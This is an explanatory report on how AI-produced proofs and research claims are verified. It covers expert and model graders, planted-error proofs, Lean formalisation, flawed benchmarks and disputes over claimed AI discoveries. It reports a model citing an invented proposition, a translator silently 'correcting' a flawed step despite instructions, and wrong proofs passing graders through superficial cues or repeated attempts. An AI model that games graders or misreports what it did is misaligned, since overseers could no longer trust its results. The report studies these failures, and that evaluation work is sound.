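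If an answer is hard to guess, matching it to an answer key is strong evidence that it is right, but much weaker evidence that the reasoning is sound, as o3's results in the Open Proof Corpus showed. An answer key also works only for questions that have a short answer somebody already knows. Many theorems have no final answer to compare.

Petrov and colleagues checked solutions from 13 models in two stages. If a solution had the right final answer, the open model GPT-OSS-120B then checked that each step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. The combined check was 93.5% accurate on 200 randomly chosen solutions. The researchers measured this by comparing its verdicts with GPT-5.4's and resolving the disagreements by hand, so an error that both models missed would not have lowered the measured accuracy.

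### Marking by experts

An expert with a marking scheme can grade the argument itself. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* introduced ProofBench, which contains 435 solutions that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 145 problems from six competitions. Five experts scored the solutions from 0 to 7, the usual olympiad scale.

One problem requires a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. Its marking scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position, 2 for deducing that a third polynomial has two consecutive zero coefficients, and 2 for proving the lemma that completes the argument. A solution with a flawed lemma can earn at most 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable.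 The graders treated the schemes as guides, so an unusual but valid proof could earn full marks.

More than one expert graded 41% of the solutions, and their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. That is good agreement, although one point can decide whether a proof passes. Partial credit also shows where an argument broke down. The main drawbacks are that grading takes many specialists (First Proof needed about 30 to referee 39 solutions) and requires a reference solution, which an open research problem doesn't have.

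### Replacing the expert with a model

The same researchers used ProofBench to develop a model grader, ProofGrader. It gives o3 the problem, a reference solution, the marking scheme and the proof, has it grade the proof five times, and takes the median score. ProofGrader's scores differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average and were within one point 78% of the time.

The marking scheme made a big difference. The table shows how o3 did in a single pass with different materials.

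| Materials | Average error | Within one point | Average over-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution and marking scheme | 0.96 | 77% | −0.01 |
| Marking scheme only | 1.07 | 73% | −0.38 |
| Reference solution only | 1.33 | 65% | +0.48 |
| Neither | 1.68 | 50% | +0.92 |

Someone who asks a model to check a new research result doesn't have the extra materials, as in the last row. Without them, o3 especially overscored bad proofs, giving those worth 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many.

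Even with the materials, ProofGrader sometimes gave too much credit to proofs whose central claims were false but which followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods. It also treated some fatal errors as minor gaps. The appearance of rigour can evidently mislead a model grader much as it misleads a person. ProofGrader gave too little credit about as often, for example by deducting points twice for one flaw.

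A grader can also choose the best of several attempts. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Experts gave the best proof for each problem an average of 4.62 points, and the one ProofGrader chose an average of 4.14. When o3 judged proofs only as correct or incorrect, its choices averaged 2.48. Fine-grained scores therefore helped a lot in choosing a proof, but even the best of the 16 was often wrong. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* that only 14 of the 29 problems had a proof worth 6 points or more.

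Mahdavi and colleagues also found that a grader's accuracy depends heavily on its instructions. A small open model, Qwen3-30B, judged 204 proofs from 2025 competitions, with each decision set by the majority of five verdicts. With a general-purpose prompt, the model accepted almost every right proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were right. With a prompt written for olympiad proofs, 58% of the proofs it accepted were right, and it still accepted 87% of the right ones. The first result implies that no more than about 18% of all the proofs were right, so with the second prompt the model accepted at most about 14% of the wrong ones.

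A grader can achieve high accuracy on a collection of proofs by using cues unrelated to the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a trivial rule on the Open Proof Corpus. It accepted a solution only if the solution contained a row of three hyphens and the problem didn't contain the word "triangle". The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often failed at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which were right more often than the others, used hyphens to separate sections. The human labels in the collection are only about 90% accurate, so it can't reliably measure the accuracy of a grader that is better than that.

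Training may improve a grader in the same superficial way. After reinforcement learning, 54% of the competition proofs the grader accepted were right, up from 23%. On problems with a known final answer, where the researchers had balanced right and wrong solutions, the share rose only from 60% to 63%. The researchers suspect that the grader had mostly learned to recognise badly presented proofs, such as those with missing justifications.

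### Proofs with planted errors

If researchers plant the errors themselves, they know what a grader should find. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They chose a target grade at random and altered a solution to earn that grade under the marking scheme. Most of the errors were logical gaps, misapplied theorems or wrong constructions. Two experts checked the resulting 48 solutions.

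To measure agreement between graders, the researchers used a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts in proportion to its square, so a difference of 4 points counts 16 times as much as a difference of 1. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The two experts scored 0.76. None of the 14 models tested on these solutions reached 0.70, a common standard for automated scoring in education, even with a reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, the best model scored 0.53.

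Writing convincing false proofs by hand is slow, so Ospanov and colleagues automated it in a procedure they call TROJAN:

1. Give a model a problem, a correct solution, the marking scheme and the points that each part of the new proof should earn.
2. Have it keep the parts that should earn full marks and plant errors in the others.
3. Have the same model, with a different prompt, judge whether the errors match the intended loss of points.
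4. Revise the proof until it passes this check twice in a row, or until five rounds have passed.

With Claude Opus 4.6, the procedure produced 200 flawed proofs from four competitions. Experts graded 50 of them, and the intended grade was within one point of theirs 83% of the time. Training Qwen3.5-27B on such proofs cut its over-scoring from 1.5 points to 0.8. But the test proofs came from the same procedure, so the improvement may be smaller on errors that models make unintentionally.

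The proposed fix, MABGrader, changes how a model arrives at a grade. For each grade from 0 to 7, the model first writes a justification. It then acts as a judge and rates how fair a justification is. At each round, it examines the grade with the highest value of

average rating so far + c × √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of the round, n is how often the model has already examined that grade, and c is a constant that the user sets. The second term is large for grades that the model has rarely examined, which stops it from settling too early on the first plausible one. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit method, after a gambler choosing between slot machines.

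The table compares 16 rounds of this method with a majority vote over 16 ordinary gradings. Both were tested on the 48 solutions in which people had planted errors, and both used a reference solution and the marking scheme.

| Model | Kappa, vote | Kappa, MABGrader | Over-scoring, vote | Over-scoring, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.66 | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.63 | +1.38 | +0.34 |
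| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.57 | +1.81 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.35 | +2.15 | +0.20 |

With ordinary voting, three of the four models overscored the flawed proofs by 1.4 to 2.2 points on average. MABGrader removed most of this excess, though it made Qwen3.5-27B score proofs too low. Agreement with the experts remained below 0.70 for all four models. The method also requires a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it doesn't yet work for new theorems.

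### How errors get past a grader

Even if a grader is right most of the time, many of the proofs it accepts can be wrong. Suppose that 20% of a model's proofs are right, and that the grader accepts 95% of the right ones and 15% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, it accepts 190 of the 200 right ones and 120 of the 800 wrong ones. Only 190 of the 310 accepted proofs, or about 61%, are therefore right.

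The result depends heavily on what share of the proofs are correct. The table also includes a stricter grader that accepts 95% of correct proofs but only 1% of wrong ones.

| Proofs that are right | Accepted proofs that are right, 15% of wrong ones accepted | Accepted proofs that are right, 1% of wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 99% |
| 20% | 61% | 96% |
| 5% | 25% | 83% |
| 1% | 6% | 49% |

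A grader that works well on competition problems can be nearly useless on open research problems, even if it is just as good at spotting errors there. It will usually be worse, because the arguments are longer and there is no marking scheme.

Repeated attempts increase the chance that a grader accepts a wrong proof. Suppose a model can't solve a problem but makes up to 16 independent attempts, stopping if the grader accepts one. If the grader rejects each wrong proof with a probability of 85%, it rejects all 16 with a probability of 0.85¹⁶, or about 7%. The model therefore has about a 93% chance of getting a wrong proof accepted. With the stricter grader, that chance is about 15%.

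A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so real attempts are not independent. If all 16 proofs had the same flaw and the first grader always judged that flaw the same way, its chance of accepting any of them would be 15%. The true figure is probably between 15% and 93%.

A second grader helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two independent graders of the first kind both had to approve a proof, about 2% of wrong proofs and 90% of right ones would pass. In the original example, an accepted proof would then be right 91% of the time. Two runs of the same model will often miss the same errors, though, so their joint approval is weaker evidence than approval from two independent graders.

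### Formal proof

Writing a proof in a formal language such as Lean avoids the risk that a grader will miss a bad step, because Lean's kernel, the program at its core, checks every step. If the proof passes, the formal statement is true, barring a bug in Lean or an unsound assumption. Persuasive writing doesn't affect the result, and even 1,000 attempts add almost no risk of accepting a false proof.

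The remaining danger, as with OpenAI's manuscripts, is that the formal statement may not match the original problem. Lean's natural numbers are the whole numbers from zero upwards, and subtraction among them stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The claim that a − b is at least zero for all a and b is false in ordinary arithmetic, where 2 − 3 is −1. If someone writes it with Lean's natural numbers, the kernel will accept a very short proof, which is valid but proves a different statement from the one the reader had in mind.

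A faulty translation can also make a true result impossible to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." Mathematicians take for granted that the set is not empty. A Lean version that omits this condition is false, because an empty set has no point where the maximum could occur. In a pilot study, a leading system changed the meaning of 19% of the statements it translated from graduate-level analysis.

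Published test sets contain many such errors. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from 13 versions of five widely used collections. The checks raised 4,833 warnings and, for 398 of these, produced proof of the defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. The versions overlap, so these counts are not error rates. Some defects made problems easier, for instance by leaving out half of the question, and others made them impossible. As a result, the reported scores of proof-writing models were too high in some cases and too low in others.

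Translation seems to be least reliable where the original argument is wrong. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system translated students' written proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that it had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean could not process the mistaken step, so the system quietly corrected it, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. If the same thing happens to a model's flawed proof, the result will be a valid formal proof of a corrected argument, and the reader may wrongly conclude the original was sound.

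The software around the kernel can fail too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let a search command report success without a complete proof. At least three claimed proofs from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and there is now a stricter checker, Comparator, that accepts only a short list of assumptions.

A specialist still has to read the formal statement and its definitions, but this normally takes far less time than checking the proof. Writing the formal proof takes the most work. OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary language. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the Lean version needed 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it depended on a deep theorem that nobody had added to Lean's library.

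Epoch AI has also tested how well models can both solve and formalise research problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom picked 68 significant unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, and each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra produced verified Lean solutions to two, which cost $218 and $247. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five in total, but its attempts together cost more than $220,000.

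Solving even two such problems is impressive, since none had a known solution before August 2026. However, the low scores are a poor measure of how often models find correct ideas, because a model that found a proof but ran out of money while formalising it would be scored as failing. The guarantee also depends on the statements being correct. An AI system wrote 18 of the 68, and Epoch AI warns that they may contain errors.

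### Running code and following citations

Many research answers rest on computations, experiments or earlier papers. A reader can rerun a calculation to check whether it gives the reported result. A match rules out invented results and many careless errors. Rerunning often takes little effort, although repeating a large experiment may take as much work as the original. It does not show that the experiment answers the research question, which is where the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested fell short.

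Citations need up to three checks. The reader confirms that the cited work exists, then that it contains the claimed result, and then that the result applies in the new setting. Anyone with access to a library can do the first check, but the third can require an expert. In First Proof, GPT-5.5 Pro cited a proposition it had invented, which the second check would have revealed. Only the third would have revealed its misuse of a real theorem on another problem.

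Software developers automate part of this work by writing tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 programming tasks, a model receives a description of a fault in a real program and has to repair the code. Tests that the model cannot see then check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works. A pass shows that the code behaves correctly in the tested cases, so its value depends on how well the tests match the task.

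### Verifiers need checking too

Many SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests that did not match the task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Those tasks make up 16% of the full collection, and the tasks OpenAI didn't audit may also have flaws.

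In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task's tests required a function named get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three faults.

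These flaws remained after an earlier review. OpenAI built the collection in 2024 by having three experts examine each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. After the 2026 audit, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are also broken.

Answer keys have also contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. For the corrected version, released in June, Epoch AI repaired 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board, while the ranking of models stayed similar. The original version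 had therefore understated models' mathematical ability but was still a fair guide to which was best.

As models improve, errors in the answer key will account for a larger share of their apparent failures. Suppose a key is wrong for 5% of problems, and that a model and the key never give the same wrong answer. A model that is right half the time is right in only about 5% of the cases where it disagrees with the key, while a model that is right 90% of the time is right in about 31% of them. Having experts recheck the questions that strong models fail is therefore a good way to find bad questions. Until someone has done this, a low score on a hard test is weak evidence of inability.

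## When does a correct answer show general capability?

Experts can confirm that an answer is correct without knowing how the system arrived at it. Inferring a general ability from the answer requires ruling out other explanations, such as recall of a published solution or one lucky attempt out of a thousand.

### Rival explanations

| How the system got the answer | What to expect on a new problem | Most useful evidence |
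|---|---|---|
| It recalled or looked up a known solution | Success only if someone has published a solution | A search of the literature and the training data |
| It adapted the solution to a similar problem | Success if the literature contains something close | A comparison with the nearest published work |
| It was lucky in one of many attempts | Usually failure | The number of attempts, including failed ones |
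| People guided it | Success with similar guidance | The prompts and logs |
| It used a method that works generally | Usually success | Results on new problems of the same kind |

A correct answer may not be evidence of problem-solving ability if the system recalled it. In the earlier refereeing example, a pass had a likelihood ratio of 18. If incapable systems can find the solution in a published paper, they may pass as often as capable ones, which would reduce the ratio to 1.

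Adaptation is harder to judge, because mathematicians adapt each other's proofs all the time. ProofCouncil passed First Proof's Problem 2 by closely following a published paper, so it could evidently adapt a method to a similar problem. That ability is useful, but it gives little reason to think the system could have solved the problem without the paper.

Nobody writes a valid ten-page proof by pure chance, but luck can determine which attempts succeed. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of solving each of 300 open problems. It will solve three on average and has about a 95% chance of solving at least one. If its developer announces only the successes, readers may conclude that the system can solve open problems, although it fails on 99% of them.

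### Problems that were already solved

Thomas Bloom, who picked the problems for Epoch AI's test, also runs a website that lists problems posed by Erdős. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, said that GPT-5 had succeeded with ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president of science, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. He later deleted the post.

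Bloom objected immediately. As The Decoder reports, he explained that "open" on his site means only that he personally doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers that contained the solutions.

The solutions were correct, so exposing Weil's mistake required checking where they came from, not just checking the mathematics. GPT-5 had shown that it was good at searching the literature, which is valuable in itself, since it found papers that the person who maintains the list had missed. Over the following months, AI tools helped move about 100 problems into the site's "solved" column. Most of that help was also literature search, but in many cases models combined known theorems. Counting solved problems would not have distinguished these two quite different abilities.

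### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had made a biological discovery with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. Claude found them in the genes of jumbo phages, viruses that infect bacteria. Each enzyme's gene was next to a series of repeated DNA sequences, a pattern that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind much of modern gene editing.

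Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases in a huge database of DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 candidates, Anthropic narrowed these to the 20 most compelling, and one agent noticed the repeats.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group had not published its findings, but The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says he shared them with Claude in drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes while using it for writing and other tasks. Mestre fears that Anthropic used this material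 to train later models. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing the system.

Mestre gives two reasons for suspicion. The first is that Claude found the result quickly, even though the enzymes are rare and the repeats are hard to distinguish from random sequences. But 950 agents working for 21 hours add up to about 20,000 hours, or more than two years of continuous work, so the speed is not very surprising. The second is that Claude supported its finding with data from a 2022 experiment that his group had also analysed and discussed with Claude. This overlap is suggestive, but anyone who wanted to know whether jumbo phages produce these RNA molecules would look for an experiment of that kind, and there are probably few. Mestre accepts that the overlap could be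 a coincidence.

Claude could also have learned of the enzymes from a patent application, without seeing anyone's conversations. In 2023 a company that Mestre had advised applied to patent a number of reverse transcriptases, including the ones he had found, and patent applications normally become public after about 18 months. Claude is less likely to have learned of the repeats this way, because Mestre's group identified them with the help of an analysis it did only about a year ago. Anthropic considers the repeats an important part of Claude's contribution.

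Who found the system first is partly a separate question from what Claude can do. If Claude found it independently, Mestre deserves credit for finding it earlier, but his work doesn't make Claude's success any weaker as evidence of ability. If Claude drew on Mestre's drafts, the discovery is much weaker evidence, however original it looked to Anthropic's scientists.

Records of the training data, the full prompts and the logs could settle much of this. A new trial would be better evidence of general ability. Biologists could choose several systems that a few laboratories know about but have never published or shown to an AI company, and count how many the agents find. Even success would show only that the agents can find promising candidates. Outside scientists told Scripps News that the enzyme result was early and incremental, and nobody has yet determined what the system does.

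### A result that experts accepted as new

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points, among n points in a plane, that can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs, since most points have four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points.

Erdős did better in 1946 by using a longer distance within the grid. Because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², most points in a large grid have 16 others at a distance of √65, which gives about 8n pairs. Shrinking the whole grid then turns √65 into 1. Numbers that are the sum of two squares in more ways give more pairs, and the best grids of this type reach

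n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent approaches zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could beat this by much, in the sense that any extra term would always approach zero.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. The model replaced the whole numbers behind Erdős's grid with a series of more complicated number systems and used known theorems to show that suitable ones exist.

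Recall of a known solution can't explain the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026), Noga Alon writes that every mathematician in the field had probably thought about the problem. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, says he would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a person had written it.

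Human help seems to explain little of it either. OpenAI says it gave the problem, as part of a collection, to a general-purpose model with no special training in mathematics and no software to guide its search. Bloom says that the original proof was completely valid but that mathematicians later made it significantly better, and the companion paper describes one of the model's steps as unnecessarily subtle.

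The model adapted existing ideas. Bloom calls the construction a natural, though far from trivial, generalisation of Erdős's grid. An Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026) argues that the model introduced no new technique. By that standard, though, much good human mathematics would not be original either.

Bloom also explains why people had missed the construction. A mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to generalise the grid, and know the relevant number theory well. Each condition is fairly unusual, and few people would have met all four. The model met them partly through its breadth of knowledge and partly because it could pursue approaches that a person might consider a waste of time.

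### How much can patient search explain?

Gowers at first thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether AI would soon make mathematicians unnecessary, and was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had instead found a counterexample. He doesn't claim that the model was merely lucky, but he explains that one could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky, whereas a proof would probably have required a major new idea.

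To make the comparison more precise, Gowers and his group at Cambridge measure the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints amount to k yes-or-no choices, an expert without them could try every combination. The difficulty is then roughly

2^k + t

where t is the time it takes to work out the proof once the hints are known. With 10 choices there are 1,024 combinations, which a patient system could try. With 40 there are about a trillion. Persistence can therefore make up for a lack of insight when the hints are short, but it soon becomes useless as they get longer.

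For the unit distance problem, Gowers suggests that an expert might need to be told to look for a counterexample, generalise the standard construction, and try a sequence of increasingly complex number systems. He guesses that these hints are fairly short in total, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture would have needed much longer ones, because it used surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. He admits that he is "speculating wildly".

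Hints may look shorter once someone has found the answer. Jacob Tsimerman briefly tried to construct a counterexample and failed. He found the increasing complexity intimidating, and he warns against calling a finished proof obvious. Sawin gives a mathematical reason why the last hint was hard to guess. The most natural generalisation keeps one number system fixed and recovers Erdős's bound whichever system is chosen, so a mathematician who tried it would have seen no reason to go further.

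Patient search is also general in the sense that a system can apply it to problems nobody has solved. We can measure how well it works only by counting the failures. OpenAI later measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem when given different amounts of computation, which helps to show whether the first success was a fluke. That test doesn't account for luck in the choice of problem. Daniel Litt points out that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some, so the share solved across the list would be more informative than any single success.

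### Changing the problem

Researchers can test whether a model is recalling answers by giving it problems it cannot have seen. First Proof's problems were unpublished, and GPT-6 Astra passed on seven out of ten in October 2026, so it must be able to do more than repeat solutions. Contamination is a serious concern for older tests. Ananya notes in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included parts of two well-known benchmarks.

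Another approach is to alter a familiar problem without changing the method it requires. A model's accuracy should stay about the same if it has learned the method and fall if it has memorised the problem. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) applied this test to school arithmetic problems. Changing the names and numbers lowered the models' accuracy by 1 to 9 percentage points, which suggests that they had memorised some details but could mostly solve the altered problems too.

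Adding an irrelevant fact lowered accuracy much more, by up to 65 points. Suppose Ana picks 40 apples and Ben picks 25, five of which are small. They have 65 apples in total, but a solver who assumes that every number matters may subtract the five small ones. Memorising particular problems does not explain so large a drop very well. The models may instead have learned to use every number they are given, which works on most school exercises because they rarely contain useless numbers. The drop was only 17 points for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, so even in 2024 the weakness was less severe in some models.

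Researchers have also tested whether rewording a question changes a model's answer. In a study that Ananya describes, Erik Arakelyan and colleagues gave six models pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other. They kept only the pairs that each model first classified correctly, and paraphrased the second sentence without changing its meaning, for example from "Sweat built up upon his face" to "The sweat had built up on his face". On sentences from outside the training data, the models changed up to 58% of their decisions. Some of the first answers were presumably lucky guesses, which might have changed even without a paraphrase, so the figure may exaggerate the effect of the wording.

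One way to check whether a correct answer shows general capability is to remove the information that makes the question answerable and see whether the model still does well. Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this with the Winograd Schema Challenge, where a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. For example, if a tree falls through a roof and someone has to get "it" repaired, "it" is the roof. A model could answer correctly just because people write about repaired roofs more often than repaired trees. When the researchers made the sentences nonsensical, the model RoBERTa still chose the expected answer at least 60% of the time, compared with at most 50% from guessing. Part of its score on the real test therefore came from word associations.

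Ananya reports that Nouha Dziri and colleagues had GPT-4 and two older models multiply numbers of different lengths. The models were perfect with one- and two-digit numbers but got almost nothing right with four- and five-digit ones. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on a large set of multiplication problems, and it did almost perfectly on those but poorly on new ones. Some of its right answers came after completely wrong intermediate steps, which suggests it had memorised those answers.

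A counterfactual test changes a rule that the model has met many times. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. GPT-4 scored above chance on problems like this but did far better in base 10. It must have learned something about addition beyond memorised sums, but it could not apply it reliably under the new rule. Most people would also do worse in base 9, so a lower score alone does not prove that a model lacks the concept.

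A model can also state an idea correctly without being able to use it. A tester might ask for the definition of a prime number, the primes in a list, and a new example. A person who gives a good definition can probably do the other two. In a study by Dziri and colleagues, GPT-4 and other models often could not answer questions about AI-generated text or images, so it was unsafe to infer the other abilities from a good definition in their case.

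Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and far more capable systems have replaced them. The methods remain useful, but the old failure rates should not be applied to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. But success on new mathematical problems doesn't prove that the old weaknesses are gone. First Proof's problems contain few deliberate distractions, while a real research question may include a lot of irrelevant background.

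### When a failure misleads

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A good mathematician may fail a test because she is tired or misreads the instructions. A language model may likewise fail because of its prompt, its tools, or a limit on how much it can write.

A limit on output can look like a limit on reasoning when models are tested on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, so 10 discs need 1,023 moves and 20 need more than a million. If a tester requires every move in writing, a model may run out of space even though it could describe the method and write a short program to produce the moves. Testing a model on an impossible puzzle is even less fair, because the correct answer, that no solution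 exists, could be marked wrong.

The harness and the budget can also hide an ability. In First Proof, GPT-6 Astra did better alone than MerLean did, so someone who had seen only MerLean's score would have seriously underestimated the model. A low budget had a similar effect in Epoch AI's test on Erdős problems.

A better score in another harness doesn't always reflect the model's own ability. If the harness only stores notes or lets the model check its work, it is probably removing an obstacle. If it contains a strategy people devised for that test, some of the credit belongs to them. Trying the harness on a different kind of task would help separate these cases, because a strategy designed for one test is unlikely to work as well on another. Readers who plan to use the whole system may not care how the credit is divided, as long as their own questions resemble the test's.

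The distinction between competence and performance is also easy to abuse, because defenders of a model can blame any failure on the prompt and critics can attribute any success to memorisation. To avoid this, both sides could agree in advance on the prompts, tools and budget, and on what result would change their minds.

### What should count as general?

Critics of benchmark scores want evidence that a system's method is robust, or of how it works. Melanie Mitchell points out that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability is different from beating them on that ability. Elazar goes further and tells Ananya that a good score shows only that a model does well on that dataset. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any inference from a test, including medical licensing exams. However, examiners know roughly which skills tend to occur together in people, and they have much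 less experience with language models.

The opposing view is that general capability means doing well on many new and different tasks, whatever is happening inside the system. Its supporters can cite the correlations between benchmarks that Ilić and Gignac found, which are evidence that abilities go together. However, these correlations might also arise if the better models had trained on more material relevant to every benchmark. Results on unpublished problems are better evidence for deciding between these explanations.

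Those results increasingly favour the second view in mathematics. A system that had only memorised proofs would not have disproved the unit distance conjecture or passed most of First Proof's third batch. Gowers doubts that anyone will find something that mathematicians can do and current models cannot do at all, and he expects the remaining differences to be in efficiency. The critics still have a narrower but important point, which is that a method with a high success rate on precisely stated problems with checkable proofs may fail on other kinds of question.

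OpenAI argues that the abilities behind the unit distance proof, such as keeping a long argument coherent and connecting distant ideas, will also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. This is plausible, but the proof is weak evidence for it, because in mathematics the model could test each idea by reasoning alone, whereas a biologist has to choose an experiment and wait for the result. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were much better at engineering than at open-ended research. Newer models may do better, but testing this will require new problems in each field OpenAI names.

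## How should readers and researchers set their trust?

Few readers can check every answer a model gives them, so they have to decide which ones to check and how far to rely on the rest. Researchers have tested aids to this decision, including warnings, links to sources and marks on doubtful passages. Some help people reject wrong answers without also making them reject right ones. The gains are modest, though, and readers still need to check answers when a mistake would be serious.

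### Doubting, checking and relying

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin argue that scepticism, verification and reliance are separate, so a remedy can change one without changing the others. Their review cites an experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025) that taught people to be wary of AI as a source. This lowered participants' general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce how much specific false claims from an AI influenced them.

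An aid can even discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 American graduates eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as one figure for the whole answer, a figure for each reasoning step, or shading on each word.

People who saw a figure for each step opened a link on 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for those who saw plain answers, and ran fewer web searches. They were less sure of their own answers but agreed with the model just as often. They apparently used the figures in place of outside checks. One participant said the tool seemed to summarise all the key information.

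Shading the words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, and agreement rose for both right and wrong answers. None of the displays made people more accurate. The displays differed in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, how they drew it and how detailed it was, so the experiment can't show which differences mattered.

### Aids that mainly affect wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of explanations and source links on 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Participants saw answers from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as the system.

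| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people accept more answers of both kinds. Sources by themselves made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. (People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones, probably because the truth was surprising on these questions.)

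The best display depends on how accurate the system is. When half the system's answers were wrong, people who saw only sources got 53% of the questions right, and people who saw sources and an explanation got 52%. If the system had been right 95% of the time, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the figures would have been 71% with sources only and 77% with both. A display that helps people avoid a poor system's errors can therefore lead them to reject correct answers from a good one.

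Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the system was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. These sources were also real and relevant, which a model's references may not be.

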